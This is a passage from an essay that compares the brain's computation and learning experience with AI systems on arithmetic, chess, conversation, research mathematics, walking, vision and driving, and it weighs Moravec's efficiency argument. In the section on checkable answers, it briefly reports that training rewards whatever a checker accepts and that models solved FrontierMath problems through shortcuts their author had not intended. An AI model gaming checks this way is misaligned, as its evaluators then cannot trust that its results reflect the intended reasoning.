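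Much of that activity would have gone on anyway, because a person who is multiplying still sees the room, stays upright and breathes. It therefore seems unfair to count all of the brain's output as part of the calculation. The table shows two narrower ways of counting. The 10 percent for the regions involved is a guess, and the bottom row assumes that computation rises in proportion to the brain's energy use, which increases by about 5 percent during hard thinking.

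| What counts towards the task | Share of the brain's operations | Operations for one product |
|---|---|---|
| The whole brain | 100% | 1.5 × 10^16 |
| The regions involved | 10% | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| The added energy alone | 5% | 7.5 × 10^14 |

The choice changes the result by a factor of only 20, so it matters less than the brain-compute figure, B. With B at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the lowest estimate falls to 7.5 × 10^12, which is still several trillion times what a computer needs. With B at the top, the highest estimate rises to 1.5 × 10^18.

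The bottom row could be too high or too low. Researchers have tried to measure the energy cost of arithmetic since 1931, when William Lennox drew blood from a neck vein in 15 hospital patients as they worked on a sheet of problems. The blood leaving the brain contained more oxygen than before, which seemed surprising because a brain using more oxygen should leave less in the blood. Lennox suggested that blood flow had increased by more than the brain's use of oxygen, and later work has confirmed that this happens. A 1955 study by Louis Sokoloff and colleagues used a slightly different method and did not reproduce the result.

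Modern scanners have not removed the difficulty, because the most common type tracks changes in blood oxygen and does not measure energy use directly. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* compared this signal with measurements of oxygen use while people did calculations, and found that the two can move in opposite directions. A region that appears bright on a scan may therefore not be using more energy.

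To compare tasks, it seems best to ask what a person can't do while calculating. Someone can walk while multiplying but can hardly recite the alphabet, so the calculation occupies the systems for speech and working memory and leaves those for balance mostly free. That favours something like the middle row. Counting only the added energy would miss circuits that were already active and have switched to the problem.

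### Moravec's rewired brain

Moravec made the same point in 2000 by imagining a brain with different wiring. By his account, tens of billions of neurons in the visual and motor systems struggle to process one digit a second. If a "mad computer designer" rewired the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the total would be

10^10 × 100 = 10^12 calculations per second

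That is a million times the speed of a 1-MIPS computer. On this view, early computers seemed powerful only because people judged them by arithmetic, which human brains are very bad at.

Moravec's figure implies fewer than ten neurons per circuit, which looks optimistic because a two-digit multiplier needs 238 gates. With one neuron per gate, 86 billion neurons would make about 360 million multipliers. If each computed 100 products a second, together they would complete about 5 × 10^11 products in the fifteen seconds a person needs for one.

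Real neurons could not sustain this firing rate. The brain's energy supply may hold their average closer to one spike per second, which would cut the total a hundredfold. Neurons are also unreliable, so exact arithmetic might need a hundred of them for each gate to keep errors down. The rewired brain would still complete about 50 million multiplications in fifteen seconds.

The argument therefore shows convincingly that people calculate slowly mainly because of how their neurons connect, rather than because the neurons are slow or noisy. It is weaker evidence that natural selection has neglected reasoning, because a machine built for a single job will nearly always do that job better than a flexible one made from the same parts, and the brain rewired for arithmetic could not see, speak or find food.

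Moravec's argument also lacks a comparison with vision. To show that the brain uses its neurons better for seeing than for arithmetic, we would need to know how well a brain could see if the same designer rewired all of it for sight, which nobody can calculate yet. The improvement might be small, as Moravec's account of evolution implies, but it could also be very large.

### A language model doing the same sum

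A language model that multiplies step by step wastes computation in a similar way. A model with 10 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^10 operations for each token. If it writes out the working for 47 × 36 in 50 tokens, the total is

50 × 2 × 10^10 = 10^12 operations

The chip carries out some 500 billion multiplications, about half of its operations, to produce one product that it could have computed directly in a single step.

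The chip itself is good at arithmetic. The waste comes from making it calculate through a large pattern-recognising network. Likewise, people may calculate badly because their brain tissue, though sound, runs a network suited to other problems.

The model's errors and methods also seem somewhat like a person's. Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time. Later models do much better, partly because they write down intermediate steps instead of producing the whole answer at once, much as a person uses paper to relieve working memory.

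In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another computed the last digit exactly, and the model combined the two. Dehaene describes something similar in people, who seem to estimate the size of a product while still working out its exact value.

The comparison does not prove that brain tissue is equally good at everything. Engineers know that a chip can multiply because they designed the circuit, and a language model can also pass the problem to an ordinary program on the same machine. Neuroscientists have no such independent way to test what cortical tissue can do. The circuits people use for exact steps might be poorly suited to the task and less refined than those for vision.

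On Moravec's account, the brain should be much more efficient at number sense than at written arithmetic, because number sense is far older. Yet an adult takes roughly half a second to decide that 9 is larger than 5. That is about 5 × 10^14 operations if the whole brain is counted, and a computer needs only one. The brain looks inefficient even at this old skill because comparing two digits takes so little computation. An animal choosing the bush with more berries has to start from an image, and even a fairly small vision network such as EfficientNet-B2 uses about a billion operations to process one.

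## What it takes a machine to reason

Chess has exact rules, like arithmetic, but nobody can calculate a game to its end, so a player has to judge positions as well as work out moves. It was the first contest of this kind in which a machine of known speed beat the world's best human player.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. It tries each legal move, each reply to it and so on to a chosen depth, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards on the assumption that both sides pick their best move. Deep Blue did most of this on 480 purpose-built chips when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips*, estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, which gives

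200 × 10^6 × 40,000 = 8 × 10^12 instructions per second

Moravec used a lower figure for Deep Blue, 3 million MIPS, or 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is about one thirtieth of the 10^14 he had estimated for the whole brain by scaling up from the retina. Because Deep Blue and Kasparov were nearly equal at chess, he inferred that Kasparov applied his brainpower to the game with an efficiency of 1/30. He found this plausible for perhaps the best player ever, working on a problem that brains did not evolve to solve, and took it as support for the 10^14 estimate. With Hsu's number, the fraction would be about 1/12.

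The inference depends on champion-level chess requiring as much computation as Deep Blue used, but the amount required varies greatly with the method. For example, Deep Blue stopped considering replies to a move once it found one that refuted it. If a program using this shortcut happens to try the best moves first, it can get the same result from N positions as it would from N² without the shortcut. Deep Blue searched nearly 40 billion positions for each move, so the shortcut reduced its search by a factor of up to 40 billion.

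Programmers have since found many more ways to reduce the computation chess needs. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes a test of Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in 10,000 simulated games against slowed-down copies of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached a rating of 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS, about the speed of a 1994 desktop PC. Champion-level chess therefore needs at most about 7 × 10^7 operations per second, some 44,000 times less than Moravec's figure for Deep Blue and less than half of what HOVER needs to keep a humanoid robot upright. McCarthy had predicted this kind of fall in the computation required.

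The exact figure is uncertain because the test gave the slowed-down program as much memory as the full-speed one, which a 1994 PC would not have had, and because the conversion to MIPS could be wrong by tens of percent. Programmers also refined Stockfish with the help of much faster computers. But the margin is comfortable, since according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the program still rates about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 desktop PC, which implies a score of about 70 percent against a player rated 2850. Programs that judge positions with a neural network need more computation. For example, Leela Chess Zero needs about twice as much as Stockfish to reach 3,000.

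Using Stockfish's 68 MIPS instead of Deep Blue's 3 million lowers the estimate of Kasparov's efficiency from 1/30 to about one part in 1.5 million. This makes Moravec's check on his brain figure much weaker. He had no independent evidence of how efficiently a champion should use the brain, so he could have called 1/1,000 plausible too. The comparison could only count against brain figures below Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS, and Stockfish lowers that floor to 68 MIPS, far below any serious estimate. The fraction also doesn't show how much of Kasparov's brain was at work.

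### The cost of a token

No program for conversation needs as little computation. The best systems are large language models, which produce text one token at a time. Most of a model's parameters are weights. To calculate each output of a layer, the network multiplies every incoming number by its own weight and adds up the products. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights, so it needs about a million multiplications and a million additions. This is the source of the usual figure of two operations per active parameter for each token. The figure leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which is small for short texts but can exceed the rest for very long ones.

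Many recent models contain a large number of sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. People speak at roughly 150 words per minute, or 3.3 tokens per second. At that pace the model needs

2 × 32 × 10^9 × 3.3 ≈ 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is one five-thousandth of 10^15, and one fiftieth of the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A newer model with ten times as many active parameters would still be below the range. If Kimi K2 counts as matching people at everyday written conversation, the brain's relative efficiency at that task is at most 0.0002. Some readers will think calling it a match is too generous to the model, because it makes mistakes that people don't. But it also discusses far more subjects, in far more languages, than any one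 person can.

Memory is the more demanding requirement. The computer has to keep all of Kimi K2's sub-networks in memory, which takes a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers could do a trillion calculations per second and store a trillion bytes. In principle, one of those machines could have held a conversation at the pace of speech, if engineers had known what to load into it and could have moved the data fast enough.

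### The cost of a hard problem

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Users usually don't see most of these steps, but a hidden token takes as much computation as a visible one. If Kimi K2 wrote 100,000 hidden tokens before answering a question, it would use 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP, or about six seconds of the brain's computation with B at 10^15. A hundred parallel attempts of that length would use eleven minutes' worth.

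The leading models are probably larger, but OpenAI does not publish their sizes. The following estimates assume 100 billion active parameters, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. For a model ten times as large, the estimates would be ten times as high.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 43 research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 in September 2026, as 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. Epoch's own tests allow a model up to a million tokens per problem, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. At that limit, one problem takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is as much computation as the brain does in just over three minutes. The brain of a researcher who spent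 eight hours on the problem would do about 140 times as much.

Those problems have known answers. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts this very roughly to between 1 million and 20 million tokens.

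That average includes only the successes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and 63 percent of the 372 results were full solutions, so the model attempted about 17 problems for each one it fully solved. If the failed attempts used as many tokens as the successful ones, each full solution took between 17 million and 340 million tokens, or 3 × 10^18 to 7 × 10^19 FLOP.

A more controlled test points to a similar cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five AI models 68 open problems and a budget of up to $300 each per problem, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 percent), and the other models solved none. Astra's run therefore cost at most about $10,000 per solution. At its price of $50 per million output tokens, $10,000 buys about 200 million tokens, which is within the range for the October results.

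Suppose a mathematician would have needed six months of full-time work for one of the October problems. That is about 3.7 million seconds, so

3.7 × 10^6 × 10^15 = 3.7 × 10^21 brain operations

The model's total is between 50 and 1,100 times smaller. The advantage is much less certain than in chess, because it disappears if the model has a trillion active parameters and B is at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Six months is also a guess. Some of the 372 problems might have taken an expert a few weeks, and experts had failed to solve others for decades.

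### Famous conjectures

The best-known problems took far more computation. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the resources: about 10,000 agents working at once, 88 hours, and roughly 130 billion output tokens. At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the total is

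1.3 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^11 = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

With B at 10^15, that is as much as one brain would do in about three and a half years of full-time work. While they ran, the agents used about as much computation per second as 80 brains. The true total is higher, because the agents also read one another's 2.7 million messages. This estimate leaves that reading out, since OpenAI gives no figure for input tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

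No one knows how long the problem would have taken a person, since no person had solved it. If it would have taken one mathematician a 40-year career, the brain's relative efficiency at the problem is about 0.1, or about 1 if the model had a trillion active parameters. Both values are much closer to those for vision than to those for arithmetic.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. At a guess of 40 characters per line, a typist entering ten characters per second would need almost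 ten years of full-time work to copy it. Writing it once would take a model with 100 billion active parameters only about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or ten hours of brain computation, although finding the proof surely took much more. Part of the machine's advantage here is that it writes faster than a person, which is missed when we measure only the computation it needs to work at human pace.

### Does low efficiency explain the order of events?

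If machines took over reasoning early because the brain is inefficient at it, they should have started with the tasks where the brain is least efficient relative to machines. The table gives the compute a machine needs to do each task at a person's pace, with B set to 10^15. For research problems, this is the model's total compute divided by the six months assumed for the mathematician.

| Task | Running cost (operations per second) | Relative efficiency, at most | Machines matched people |
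|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 0.07 | 7 × 10^-17 | 1950s or earlier |
| World-champion chess | 7 × 10^7 | 7 × 10^-8 | 1997 |
| Naming objects in ordinary photographs | 10^10 | 10^-5 | 2010s |
| Conversation in writing | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^-4 | 2020s |
| Open research problems in mathematics | 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 | 0.001 to 0.02 | 2026, for some problems |
| Naming objects seen from odd angles | 2 × 10^13 | 0.02 | 2020s |

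The order of the table fits the explanation fairly well, but it doesn't separate reasoning tasks from perception tasks. Research mathematics is among the most abstract things people do, yet it takes a machine almost as much computation as robust object recognition, and far more than naming the objects in an ordinary photograph. The tasks at the top have a short exact procedure, or a small set of rules that a program can search quickly. Moravec's claim that the brain is bad at reasoning holds for these closed problems, but the evidence so far doesn't show that the brain is less efficient, relative to machines, at open-ended reasoning than at vision.

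That could change, because the programs for research mathematics are very new. The resources known to be needed for champion-level chess fell about 44,000-fold in roughly two decades after Deep Blue. A similar fall in mathematics would put the brain's relative efficiency at mathematics below 10^-6. Image recognition programs have had longer to become efficient, which makes the brain look better at mathematics in the comparison.

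Low computing requirements also don't explain when machines mastered these tasks, because they determine only the earliest possible date. A few supercomputers of the late 1970s were about as fast as the 68-MIPS machine on which Stockfish would match Kasparov, so hardware for champion-level chess existed roughly twenty years before a program beat him. For conversation, the gap between the machines of 1998 and the first fluent chatbots was even longer. In both cases the hardware could have run the finished program, but nobody had the program yet.

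### Abundant text

Language models had far more data to learn from than robots did, an advantage unrelated to the brain's efficiency. The data is especially good in mathematics, which has centuries of proofs written out step by step. This difference in data explains well why machines improved so quickly at language and mathematics after 2020. It doesn't explain their skill at arithmetic, and it explains little about their skill at chess, where programs such as AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against themselves.

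One objection to the whole comparison is that if a language model stores reasoning people have already done, it may run efficiently because it only looks up answers that human brains worked out long before, with much more effort. The term "stochastic parrots", from 2021, is a well-known expression of this view. Aaronson (2026) mocked the label in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

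A model that proves an open conjecture can't simply have looked up the proof, because none existed. A weaker objection remains, that the model only recombined known work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results and techniques, and they note that recombination can be genuine research. One of OpenAI's October proofs, an important step towards the Riemann hypothesis, seems to lie towards the recombination end. Leech and colleagues report that it introduces a new technique, but that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without the full hypothesis.

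The human work that a machine draws on can also be quite recent. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on problems related to Navier–Stokes for almost a year, using AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see that work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly, but it could not rule out that data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

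Human mathematicians also depend on stored reasoning. Someone who proves a theorem today relies on textbooks, colleagues and thousands of earlier proofs, and the six-month estimate includes none of that work. It is therefore fair to compare the computation a trained model uses with the computation a trained person uses. The objection is stronger against the idea that reasoning inherently takes little computation. If a model solves a problem in three hours because people spent centuries developing the methods, the three hours measure only the work of using those methods, and finding them may have required vastly more computation.

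### Answers that a program can check

A second rival explanation is that machines improve fastest where a program can check whether they have succeeded. A model can attempt a problem thousands of times, a program can mark each attempt without human help, and training can then reinforce whatever led to the correct ones. The rules of chess determine who has won, Lean can check mathematical proofs, and a FrontierMath answer is a short piece of code that a computer compares with the right result. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, November 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann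 Hypothesis*).

This explanation is hard to separate from low brain efficiency because both often apply to the same tasks. Arithmetic and chess have exact rules, so they take little computation, are unlike anything our ancestors had to do, and are easy to score. Telling the two explanations apart requires tasks for which they predict different results.

Walking is an ancient skill, so on Moravec's account it should be among the last that machines master. Yet robots mastered it before housework, and a simulator can check automatically whether a robot has stayed upright, while success at housework is harder to score. Explaining a proof is among the most recent human skills, so on the same account it should be among the first that machines master, but no program can reliably judge whether an explanation makes sense to a reader. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change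 Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the Riemann proof passed every machine check, while Alpöge's attempt at a readable version grew to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, because a proof of 17 million lines might be impossible to explain well. In both cases, how easily a machine can check success predicts the outcome better than the age of the skill does.

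Checkability has weak points as an explanation. Training rewards whatever the checker accepts, which may differ from the reasoning people had in mind. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems that earlier models solved correctly using numerical shortcuts the problems' author had not intended. Models also learned to converse fluently without any program that could grade conversation, although ordinary text provides a kind of check, because training can compare a model's guess at the next token with the one the writer used. And a search can require a lot of computation even when its result can be checked. The Navier–Stokes proof was as checkable as any other in Lean, but it still took 10,000 agents.

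## How much experience each skill needs

The models that now prove theorems learned from far more text than any mathematician could read. So even where a machine matches a person's performance using similar resources, the person may have needed far less computation and experience to learn the skill. On Moravec's account, we might expect this advantage to be largest for skills that are old in evolutionary terms, because evolution has had time to do part of the learning in advance.

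### The computation in a lifetime

A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30. With B at 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain's computation over that time is

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Erdil puts the brain's training computation at 10^23 to 10^25. This estimate is generous because it counts everything the brain computes in 30 years, whether or not the person learns from it.

The table compares this lifetime with the computation used to train several AI systems. The figure for ResNet-152 is Carlsmith's and the others are Epoch AI's.

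| System | Training computation (FLOP) | Brain lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 10^19 | 0.00001 |
| π0.5 (robot model, 2025) | 6.1 × 10^22 | 0.06 |
| OpenVLA (robot model, 2024) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GR00T-N1.5 (robot model, 2025) | 5.8 × 10^23 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4 (language model, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 |
| Grok 4 (language model, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Epoch AI also estimates that the training computation of frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use roughly as much computation as 5,000 brain lifetimes.

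As of August 2025, the largest models for handling objects took only about 1 percent as much computation to train as frontier models in other fields. Even that figure includes the training of any language or vision model that a robot model builds on. The robot-specific part of GR00T-N1.5's training took about 10^23 FLOP. But these figures leave out the computation used to simulate robots or generate data. One model that Nvidia developed to generate such data took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as an earlier version of GR00T.

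Robots have not yet learned to handle objects well, so these small totals don't show that the skill takes little training. Epoch AI points out that many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that train much larger models of other kinds, so the developers could presumably have used more computation. It suspects that they lacked the data and hardware to use it well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that robotics laboratories still mostly scale up their own models on their own data. But general language models now lead some robot rankings, and they may have had far more training than anything in the table.

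### Walking

For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants during free play. Those aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, gives more detail. The researchers watched 151 infants, who were on the move for about a third of the time. Six hours of such play would come to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls a day. (*Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* uses a lower figure of about 9,000 steps.)

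Balance improves most during the first six months of walking, according to *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters*, and children refine their gait until about age seven. At the higher rate, six months of practice comes to

14,000 × 180 ≈ 2.5 million steps

with about 18,000 falls and 350 hours of movement.

The best robot comparison is HOVER, a controller that trained for a simulated year in 50 minutes on one chip. If the controller needed about a year, that is roughly 8,760 hours of practice, or 25 times as much as the infant had.

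The robot still used much less computation. A chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s can do at most 3 × 10^17 FLOP in 50 minutes. If the infant's motor regions supply 6.5 percent of B, as estimated earlier for an adult, they do about 10^21 FLOP in six months, over 3,000 times as much. Learning to walk therefore seems to take a machine more practice but less computation than it takes an infant.

But infants learn more than HOVER does. They walk while looking around, carrying things and talking, and their bodies keep growing, as *Motor Development* (2015) points out. Adolph (2008) argues that a fixed set of walking patterns would work badly for them because they keep meeting new slopes, surfaces and obstacles.

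Infants' practice may also be unusually good. In *Variety Wins*, Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018) recorded the winding paths that infants took around a playroom and used them to train a team of simulated soccer robots. Other teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares. The team trained on infants' paths consistently beat each of the others over 1,000 matches. A toddler may therefore learn more about walking from an hour of wandering than from an hour on a straight track.

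### Seeing

A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has spent about 22,000 hours looking at the world by the age of five. At ten images per second, that is about 800 million images. The ImageNet collection used to train classifiers such as ResNet-152 has about 1.3 million photographs, about as many as the child sees in three days. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images, roughly twice the child's total.

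By this count, machines need about as much visual experience as people, but the count makes machines look more efficient than they are. Most of the child's images show the same few rooms and faces, and each is almost identical to the one before. If the child sees a clearly new scene once a minute, the total falls to 1.3 million scenes, and DINOv3 was trained on about 1,300 times as many.

Machines have also relied on labels far more than children do. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) cites a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than 10^7 labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for a year to get as many. DINOv3 learned without human labels, so the difference is smaller than it was in 2019.

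### Language

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 75,000 times the person's 200 million words.

One objection is that people also learn from their other senses. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but replies that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent. The total depends heavily on how tokens are counted. At ten images per second and 1,024 tokens per image, an 18-year-old has seen about 4 trillion tokens, over a quarter of Llama's training text. Patel's reply still seems persuasive for language, since people blind from birth miss nearly all of those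 tokens and still learn to talk.

Another possible explanation is size. Large models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. Patel tests this idea with a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a language model's error from its number of parameters, N, and training tokens, D:

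error = e + a / N^0.34 + b / D^0.28

Here e, a and b are constants. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the term for size is 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.82 times the term for data. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without increasing the error. The model would then need less data by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

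That is far too little to explain a gap of 75,000. But the formula describes how developers trained models in 2022, and a network that learns differently need not follow it.

The brain also uses much more computation per word than Llama's training used per token. At 2,000 words an hour, a person hears a word every 1.8 seconds, and in that time the brain does 1.8 × 10^15 operations. Llama's training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 2.5 × 10^12 per token, which is some 700 times less. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with the word, but people may need less data partly because they think more about what they hear.

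Machines can learn from less experience by doing more computation. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, its average score across a set of Atari games was above the human baseline, although it did badly at some games that need long exploration.

### Mathematics and driving

A pupil who solves 20 mathematics problems on each of 180 school days a year has solved about 43,000 after twelve years. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that came close to the average gold medallist on olympiad geometry problems in 2024, trained on 100 million synthetic theorems and proofs. That is about 2,300 times as many, and the pupil's total includes algebra and arithmetic as well as geometry. (The 20 problems a day is a guess, and medallists do many more.)

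Language models learn mathematics differently, but they also need a lot of practice. Patel notes that a student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training attempts each problem hundreds to thousands of times. Developers also hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single professional skill. This is a problem for the idea that a model's vast reading merely makes up for what people inherit. An educated person can learn a new programming language without hundreds of experts, but a model seems to need them even after reading much of the internet.

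Driving is another recent skill, and a teenager learns it in about 20 hours. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour, which is more than 500,000 times as long. Counting the teenager's earlier 16 years of waking life lowers the ratio to about 120. Neither ratio is a good measure of how much experience the cars needed, because they could already drive alone when they covered those miles, and Waymo also trains them in simulation.

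Much of what looks like fast learning is the use of knowledge that people gained in earlier years. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than twenty to finish the altered version.

### What animals know at birth

Some of that knowledge may come from evolution. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, meaning that the genome's rules for wiring the brain produce it without much experience. A colt can walk within hours of birth, a squirrel can jump between trees within months, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Rats avoid the smell of fox urine without learning that foxes are dangerous, and mice take cover from a shape that looms overhead.

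He explains the advantage of innate ability with two imaginary species that perform equally well as adults. One has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50 percent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species outcompetes the second because more of its members survive that month and they breed sooner. Learning is more useful when the surroundings change too quickly for instincts to adapt by evolution. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for fruit trees, but it has to learn where they are.

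Often the genome supplies a structure that experience fills in. When young rats first explore outside the nest, their brains already map their surroundings, with particular cells becoming active at particular places, and the rats then learn the layout of each new area. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn to recognize individuals.

Zador therefore compares the training of a neural network to evolution and learning combined. A network that starts with random connections has to learn from its data what an animal is born with. On this view, comparing a robot's simulated year with only the infant's 350 hours is unfair because it leaves out what the infant inherited.

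Human infants take about a year to walk, and Zador calls people an outlier that perhaps spends more time learning than any other animal. But part of the walking pattern is evidently innate. Newborns held upright often make stepping movements, which usually disappear at about two months and return near the end of the first year, according to *Extended Skill Learning*. Nobody knows how much practice at moving their legs infants need before they can take a first step.

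Infants may also walk late more because they grow slowly than because they learn slowly. In 2009, Martin Garwicz and colleagues compared 24 species of mammal and found that the time from conception to walking depends mostly on adult brain size. People walk at about the age their brain size predicts. Some of an infant's practice may therefore only fill the time until the brain and muscles are ready, and counting it all as learning would overstate how much practice people need to learn to walk.

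### Do the ratios rise with a skill's age?

The table divides the machine's experience by the person's, so a high ratio means people learn from much less. Patel reports that developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, which the row for handling objects counts as 2 million.

| Skill | Approximate age in years | Person's experience | Machine's experience | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
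| Naming objects by sight | Hundreds of millions | 8 × 10^8 images, or 1.3 million scenes | 1.7 × 10^9 images | 2–1,300 |
| Walking | Millions (on two legs) | 350 hours | 8,760 hours | 25 |
| Handling objects | Tens of millions | 22,000 waking hours | 2 million hours | 90, but people are still better |
| Language | 100,000 or more | 2 × 10^8 words | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | 75,000 |
| Geometry problems | Thousands | 43,000 problems | 10^8 problems | 2,300 |
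| Driving | About 100 | 20 hours, or 93,000 with earlier life | 11 million hours | 120–500,000 |

The ratios are no higher for evolutionarily older skills and, if anything, are higher for newer ones. We'd expect the opposite if evolution's head start were the main reason people learn from so little experience. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the OpenAI co-founder says that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* summarises the rest of his argument, which is that evolution can explain why people are good at seeing and moving, but not why they learn mathematics, programming and driving so quickly. On that view, people have a better general method of learning than machines, which would help with any skill.

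The table fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the ratios show how much data developers used, which can be far more than a machine needed. Text is easy to get, so developers use trillions of tokens even when the last trillion helps only a little. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by the age of 12. The best of these models judge grammar well, so the ratio for grammar alone may be close to 1. They can't converse like a 12-year-old, and the ratio for conversation is unknown but probably large.

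The low ratios for old skills are also less certain than they look. HOVER needed about 4,000 times as much practice as a colt that walks two hours after birth, compared with 25 times as much as the infant. The ratio for handling objects, another old skill, is only a lower limit, because 2 million hours have not been enough for robots. If they need a thousand times that, the ratio will be higher than the one for language. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, which suggests that the hardware is adequate and the software lacks experience.

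Different standards of success also distort the comparison. A new teenage driver is much more likely to crash than an experienced one, while the public will accept Waymo's cars only if they are safer than ordinary drivers. Zador and colleagues point out that a self-driving car does not recognise a crate falling off a truck as dangerous unless its training included such accidents. Most of a fleet's miles are uneventful, so the last improvements in safety take far more driving than the first.

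The cars can also share what they learn. If 1,000 cars each drive for 1,000 hours, every one of them can benefit from a million hours of experience, whereas a person can pass on only what fits into words or demonstrations. The computation used in training can be shared too. Grok 4's training took as much computation as 500 brain lifetimes, but its developer had to do this only once, while a thousand people who learn the same profession use a thousand lifetimes between them.

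## What a single brain-compute figure can stand for

Relative efficiency divides the computation needed to run a program by B, a single figure for the whole brain. But machines need very different amounts of computation to match the brain at different tasks. A single figure has to combine these amounts, and the method of combining them affects what we can infer from it about any one task.

### What Carlsmith set out to estimate

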